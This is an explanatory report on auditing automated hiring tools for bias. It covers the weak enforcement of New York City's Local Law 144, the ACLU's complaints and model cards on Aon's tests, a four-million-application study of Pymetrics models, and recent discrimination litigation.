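| Reading audits | A standard, machine-readable format; results for more protected groups; analysis of missing data; an account of any pooling, with measures that match real cut-offs; guidelines for an overall verdict |
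| Examining the system | Greater access for auditors |
| Enforcing the law | Disclosure of who in the company reviews the results and acts on them; registration of an audit before a tool is used, with clear penalties |

The proposals on pooling bring back the kinds of documents Gerchick had worked on at Hugging Face. Auditors could be required to attach datasheets or model cards describing the audit's data and employers' cut-offs. A reader could then see, for instance, that a company interviews only the top tenth of applicants, so a comparison at the median reveals little about its decisions.

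The authors wanted auditors to have access to more than a system's inputs and outputs where feasible. They suggested letting an auditor run any test through a remote interface without seeing the vendor's trade secrets. The auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed had often struggled to get even the basic data. The law binds employers, but vendors usually hold the data, and some auditors said non-disclosure agreements had blocked them. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor". Another said a client with no data on sex had assumed an even split because the national population is roughly half male. By contrast, the ACLU's team in Allegheny County was able to retrain the model and see which variables mattered.

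The authors wrote that even all ten measures would probably not be enough. Auditors might also need licences, and employers might shop around for a favourable auditor. An audit of a single tool misses how that tool interacts with other software and with the people who make the final decision. Many of the recommendations depend on agreement about open problems in auditing, so a legislature could not simply copy them into a statute.

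### Scope, enforcement or disclosure

Another explanation for the law's poor results is that its disclosure rules were adequate, but it covered too few tools and the city did not enforce it. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Groves and colleagues found that vendors had lobbied for narrower definitions and most companies considered their tools exempt.

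To test what an applicant could find, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for documents from 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The students found audits from only 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 26 firms that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An employer without a posted audit may not use an automated hiring tool, may have judged its tool exempt, or may be hiding a bad result. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but cannot tell which of the others are violating the law, a condition the researchers called "null compliance."

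The evidence on enforcement comes mainly from a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, which covered the work of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective". Three-quarters of test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. DCWP found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, where the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems. In testimony on another bill, DCWP had said that it had received few complaints about the law and was taking an "education-first approach". Since most test calls never reached the department, the low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying.

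According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the list of 32 companies came from publications by Cornell and the ACLU. Both write for DCI, the firm behind the duplicated HireVue results, so they have an interest in the subject. The outsiders' search thus had a practical use, but a review of companies that have published audits cannot catch those that published nothing. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller disagreed and found that the department rarely used that power.

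Narrow scope and weak enforcement are good explanations for why so few audits appeared, but they don't explain as well why the published ones revealed so little. The rules themselves permit pooling, the use of the median and the exclusion of unknown applicants, so even perfect enforcement would have produced many more audits with the same gaps. Stricter enforcement would still have improved some audits, because the Comptroller's 17 potential problems included the quality of audits, their data and methods, and the independence of auditors. Groves and colleagues also blamed the narrow definition, but they thought the law's basic premise was faulty too, because publishing results does not stop an employer from using a biased tool.

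The lack of a pass mark may have reduced disclosure. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 gains nothing under Local Law 144 and gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not publishing at $547,500 a year, and noted that a federal case can cost far more. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, which the public can still read only because others had archived it. The published audits therefore probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Wright and colleagues suggested that a better law could set a minimum ratio, and pointed out that employers had no protection from liability (a "safe harbour") for results they disclose.

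The federal part of that legal threat may have weakened since. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, wrote in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the Trump administration was attacking the protection against disparate impact. If employers fear federal action less, they may be more willing to publish poor results, but they will also have less reason to correct them.

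The city department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to handle complaints better and review audits more rigorously, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. That leaves null compliance largely unaddressed, because applicants can seldom tell that an employer is using a covered tool.

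The department's position may be changing. In May 2026 a City Council member introduced a bill to create an AI oversight office within it, which supporters said would address gaps in enforcing the hiring law (Hoodline, 2026). In October its commissioner, Samuel Levine, set out an AI strategy that emphasized enforcing existing laws (The Chief, *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*). The department also has more money, more staff and a new analytics division. In November 2026 the law firm WilmerHale told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement and advised them to inventory their automated hiring tools (*Don't Try This in New York City*, 2026).

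## Using documentation in civil-rights complaints and research, 2024–2026

Local Law 144 requires some employers to publish an audit, but most job applicants in the United States have no such document. If they suspect that a hiring test discriminates, they depend on older civil-rights laws, and often on an agency that can demand records applicants cannot see.

### What a complaint has to show

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, sex and several other traits, and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) does the same for disability. Before suing under either law, an applicant must file a charge with the EEOC, which can investigate the employer. If the agency closes the case without suing, it sends the applicant a notice of the right to sue. States have their own civil-rights agencies. The FTC does not enforce employment law, but it can act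 against a vendor that deceives its customers.

In a disparate-impact case under Title VII, the applicant has to identify a practice, such as a test, and show that it rejects one group at a substantially higher rate. The employer can answer that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory method would have served the employer as well. Employers and vendors hold most of the evidence on these points, including outcomes by group, validation studies and the alternatives developers considered.

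Applicants usually have 180 or 300 days to file a complaint, depending on the state. But they generally do not know when an employer is using an automated tool, as Gerchick and Akselrod (2024) pointed out in *The Critical Role of Research in the Fight for Algorithmic Accountability*.

Complainants can make some disability claims without data on who passed a hiring test. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) bars employers from asking about disabilities or requiring medical examinations before a conditional job offer. A complainant can point to a personality test's questions to argue that it amounts to such an examination.

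### The complaint against Aon

In late 2023 the ACLU and the law firm Winston Cooks filed EEOC charges against the consulting firm Aon and an employer. Their client was a biracial, autistic applicant who had to take two Aon tests. In May 2024 the ACLU also asked the FTC to investigate Aon for marketing its tests as "bias-free" and having "no adverse impact". According to the ACLU's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024), Aon says it administers more than 30 million assessments a year.

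The ACLU could make the deception claim without data on rejected applicants by comparing Aon's advertising with Aon's own technical documentation. The advertising promised no adverse impact, without qualification. That is hard to reconcile with the documentation, which reported that every non-white group scored lower on average than white test-takers on gridChallenge, a memory game, and that the gap was largest for Black test-takers.

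The case against ADEPT-15, a personality test, is less direct. The test shows applicants pairs of statements and asks which they agree with more, and how strongly. An algorithm chooses each new pair based on earlier answers, and the test produces scores for up to 15 traits. The ACLU's client remembered the statement "I have difficulty determining how someone feels by looking at their face". A common screening questionnaire for autism includes much the same item. Ten of the 15 traits come from a standard model of personality, and a 2019 meta-analysis found that autistic people tend to score differently from others on that model. This evidence makes a disadvantage likely, but the ACLU had no ADEPT-15 scores for autistic applicants and could not show how many of them employers had rejected.

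Aon had advertised that it designed ADEPT-15 "from the ground up" to have minimal differences by disability status, among other characteristics. In 166 pages of documentation, the ACLU found only one step that addressed disability, a review of the test's statements by outside lawyers. The examples concerned words such as "seeing" and "hearing", which have no bearing on autism or depression. When Aon retested people after two weeks, the correlation between their two scores was below 0.7 for 10 of the 15 traits, although an Aon blog post advised employers not to buy tests with a reliability under 0.7.

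In its publications, Aon also argues that interviewers bring their own biases to hiring and that tests are more objective. It describes a case in which candidates who reported disabilities passed at a similar rate to those who did not. This evidence is relevant, but people with autism or depression may not disclose it to an employer, so the comparison could miss many of them. The ACLU did not compare Aon's tests with the interviews they might replace.

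The third product, vidAssess-AI, transcribes recorded interviews and scores the words against the ADEPT-15 traits. The ACLU argued that it has the problems of ADEPT-15 as well as those of speech recognition, which researchers have found works worse for Black speakers and for people with speech disabilities.

Both agencies were investigating in 2024, according to a Law360 article excerpted by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The FTC does not appear to have announced any action since. The EEOC charges probably led to a lawsuit that Winston Cooks filed in Illinois in December 2025 against Aon and MarketStar, a sales company. The *Class Action Complaint* (Winston, Cooks and Logan, 2025) does not mention the ACLU, but the law firm, the two tests, the date of the charge and the description of the applicant all match. The EEOC had dismissed that charge and issued a right-to-sue notice, neither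 of which is a finding that the tests were lawful.

The lawsuit also shows that an applicant may still not know after two years why he was rejected. The plaintiff took the tests in February 2023 and had interviews that he thought went well, then heard nothing more. He alleges that the tests contributed to his rejection, but only "upon information and belief", the legal phrase for a claim that a party believes but cannot yet prove.

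### Model cards written by a critic

The ACLU published the existing model cards for these three products in October 2024; Aon did not write them. Gerchick and Akselrod wrote that "we created" the cards to help researchers who might study the tools. *Model Card for gridChallenge Cognitive Assessment* (2024) and its two companions adapt the format that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed for developers.

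| Product | Main concern on the card | Unknown or unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| gridChallenge | Lower average scores for non-white groups in Aon's own study | Which employers use it; whether they validated it themselves |
| ADEPT-15 | Traits closely tied to autism and mental-health conditions | Which employers use it; whether they validated it themselves |
| vidAssess-AI | Reliance on ADEPT-15 and on speech recognition | Version number; any validation or adverse-impact study |

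When a critic has searched the public record and writes "unknown", the vendor has probably not published the information, whereas a developer may leave a field blank simply because it didn't bother to fill it in. The ACLU also added a heading for the vendor's claims about bias so that readers can compare the advertising with the evidence on one page, a comparison few developers would volunteer.

A critic has an incentive to find fault with a product, the opposite of a vendor's incentive. The vidAssess-AI card refers to "the discrimination inherent in ADEPT-15", which is the ACLU's conclusion, not a measured result. The card's evidence on speech recognition comes from studies of similar systems, not of vidAssess-AI itself.

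The cards also cannot report selection rates, because employers choose the cut-offs. The gap on gridChallenge shows why this matters. According to the *Class Action Complaint*, Black test-takers in a 2018 sample of 350 people scored about half a standard deviation below White test-takers. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. If an employer's cut-off passes 90% of White applicants, about 78% of Black applicants pass, an impact ratio of 0.87. If it passes 50% of White applicants, only 31% of Black applicants pass, and the ratio is 0.62. The same test can therefore satisfy or fail the four-fifths rule. (The lawsuit applies the rule to average scores, but the rule compares selection rates.)

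Outsiders also depend on documents that a vendor can withdraw. Aon posted its technical documentation on a Norwegian support site but later disabled the link, at some point after the EEOC charges. The ACLU had an archived copy, but its ADEPT-15 card cites the ACLU's own complaint instead of Aon's document.

### Research on specific products

In their October 2024 essay, Gerchick and Akselrod asked academics to study the hiring products that employers buy. Researchers had examined the types of model behind these products, and large platforms such as LinkedIn, but very little of the software that evaluates applicants. They argue that studies of specific products could show regulators and lawyers where discrimination is happening, and that employers might stop buying a tool found to be harmful, which would force the vendor to fix or withdraw it.

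Gerchick and Akselrod acknowledged that vendors rarely share data. They suggested that researchers adapt matched-pair testing, which does not require a vendor's cooperation and which civil-rights groups have long used in housing and employment. Testers send an employer two applications that are equivalent except for one trait, such as a name that suggests the applicant's race. If the employer favours one version across many pairs, the trait probably explains the difference.

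Submitting test applications works better for studying software that reads résumés than for studying Aon's tests. A researcher can change the name on a résumé, but to test ADEPT-15 for disability bias, someone would have to answer as an autistic applicant would, and the result would depend on how well they imitated one. Testers also see only whether the employer responds, so they cannot easily tell whether software or a recruiter rejected the application.

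### Four million applications through one vendor

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics, the vendor that screened all of the applications, cooperated with the study. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, Pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database. The model then either recommends each applicant or does not.

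Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants. The impact ratio is therefore 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold. Pymetrics' researchers had also pooled their results and found nothing that would prompt legal scrutiny.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, as US guidelines require. They applied the four-fifths rule and also required the difference to be statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. By this standard, 82 of 772 positions (10.6%) had adverse impact on Black applicants, and these positions drew 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions had adverse impact, and these positions drew 14.7% of applications. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most selected group in those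 positions, about 11,500 more Black applications and 29,300 more Asian applications would have gone forward.

The result confirms on real data that pooling, which Local Law 144 allows, can hide disparities. The correction also makes chance a much less likely explanation than it was for the low ratios in New York's audits. But about 60% of applicants had not stated their race, so the true ratios are uncertain, as they are in those audits. The researchers expect they undercounted the people affected.

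The researchers could also ask Pymetrics to rerun its models, which no matched-pair test allows. They obtained the results 939 applicants would have received from each of 495 models, and every applicant would have been recommended by at least 52. In practice, people apply to far fewer positions, and 4% of those who applied to ten received no recommendation. That is only about 21 people, but across all the data, complete rejections were more common than if each decision had been independent.

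The findings do not establish that any employer broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues could not determine whether the games predict good work or whether a less discriminatory model was available, and they did not know whom the employers hired. Pymetrics' game-based method may also differ from résumé screening.

The study supports part of Gerchick and Akselrod's case. It gives regulators a specific correction, which is to measure impact by position, and it reached buyers. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, reported the position-level results to its readers and warned that employers remain accountable for hiring decisions made with AI. It is unknown whether any employer changed vendors. The study is less useful to lawyers because it describes the 156 employers by industry, region and revenue without naming them, so a rejected applicant cannot learn from it whether their position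 was one of the 82.

### Objections to outside access

Vendors have reasons to refuse such requests. Their models and clients' records may be trade secrets, the data describe people who applied for jobs in confidence, and a published disparity can become evidence in a lawsuit.

The agreement between Pymetrics and the researchers' university, which Bommasani and colleagues reprinted, answers the first two objections fairly well. Pymetrics could review a paper for 30 days and remove confidential information but could not veto the findings. The university had to keep the data de-identified and encrypted, log who used them, and delete them within 24 hours of the agreement's end. This kind of controlled access lets approved researchers examine data that the public never sees.

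These protections make the results harder to check. The researchers' access ended in December 2025, about six months before they presented the paper, so another team would need a new agreement to repeat the analysis. Either side could have ended the arrangement with 30 days' notice.

Legal exposure is a harder problem. Aon's relatively detailed documentation helped the ACLU build a case against it, so a competitor could conclude that publishing less is safer. The Pymetrics agreement reduced the risk by letting the company start fixing problems before publication and have the paper record those efforts. Bommasani and colleagues still feared that their results might discourage other vendors from sharing data, or from collecting data on race at all.

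They therefore recommended that legislators consider making researcher access compulsory. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms to give researchers access to data. A general duty to provide access would remove the advantage that secretive vendors have over open ones. Vendors could still be sued, but a vendor whose tool discriminates illegally has a weak claim to keep that secret from the people the tool rejected.

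### Enforcement since 2025

Applicants now have less federal support in these disputes. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. An executive order cannot repeal Title VII, so applicants can still sue, but they are less likely to have a federal investigator gathering evidence for them. The plaintiff in the MarketStar case had 90 days to sue after receiving his notice, so the EEOC probably closed his charge in September 2025 or later. The timing is consistent with the change in policy, though his complaint gives no reason for the dismissal.

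Private lawsuits can also open records. In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in February 2023, an applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminates by race, age and disability. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants can join. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) believed this was the first such decision on AI in hiring. The court allowed the collective action even though the applicants had sought different jobs at companies that may have used the software differently.

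Business Law Today's *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous to Employers* described the case while it was still in discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. Discovery could give the plaintiffs' lawyers Workday data that no researcher has obtained. However, the Pymetrics findings suggest a possible defence. If a vendor's models disadvantage a group for some positions but not others, the vendor can argue that no single practice harmed everyone.

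The ACLU has brought complaints that rely on what applicants can see. In March 2025 it filed one over a HireVue video interview that Intuit used when a deaf employee sought promotion. As Law and the Workplace (2025) reported, she allegedly asked for human captioning, was refused, and later received automated feedback advising her to "practice active listening". Her own experience supports the disability claim, but the complaint alleges a disparate impact by race only "upon information and belief".

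In a similar case, on 6 October 2026, the ACLU (2026) and its Northern California affiliate asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, whose Emotify test asks applicants to match facial expressions to emotions. The ACLU argues that Emotify closely resembles clinical tests for autism and is therefore likely to be an unlawful medical examination when employers use it before a job offer. The department can assess that argument by examining the test. To find out whether Emotify screens out autistic applicants more often than others, it would need results from Criteria or its clients and a way to identify the autistic applicants.
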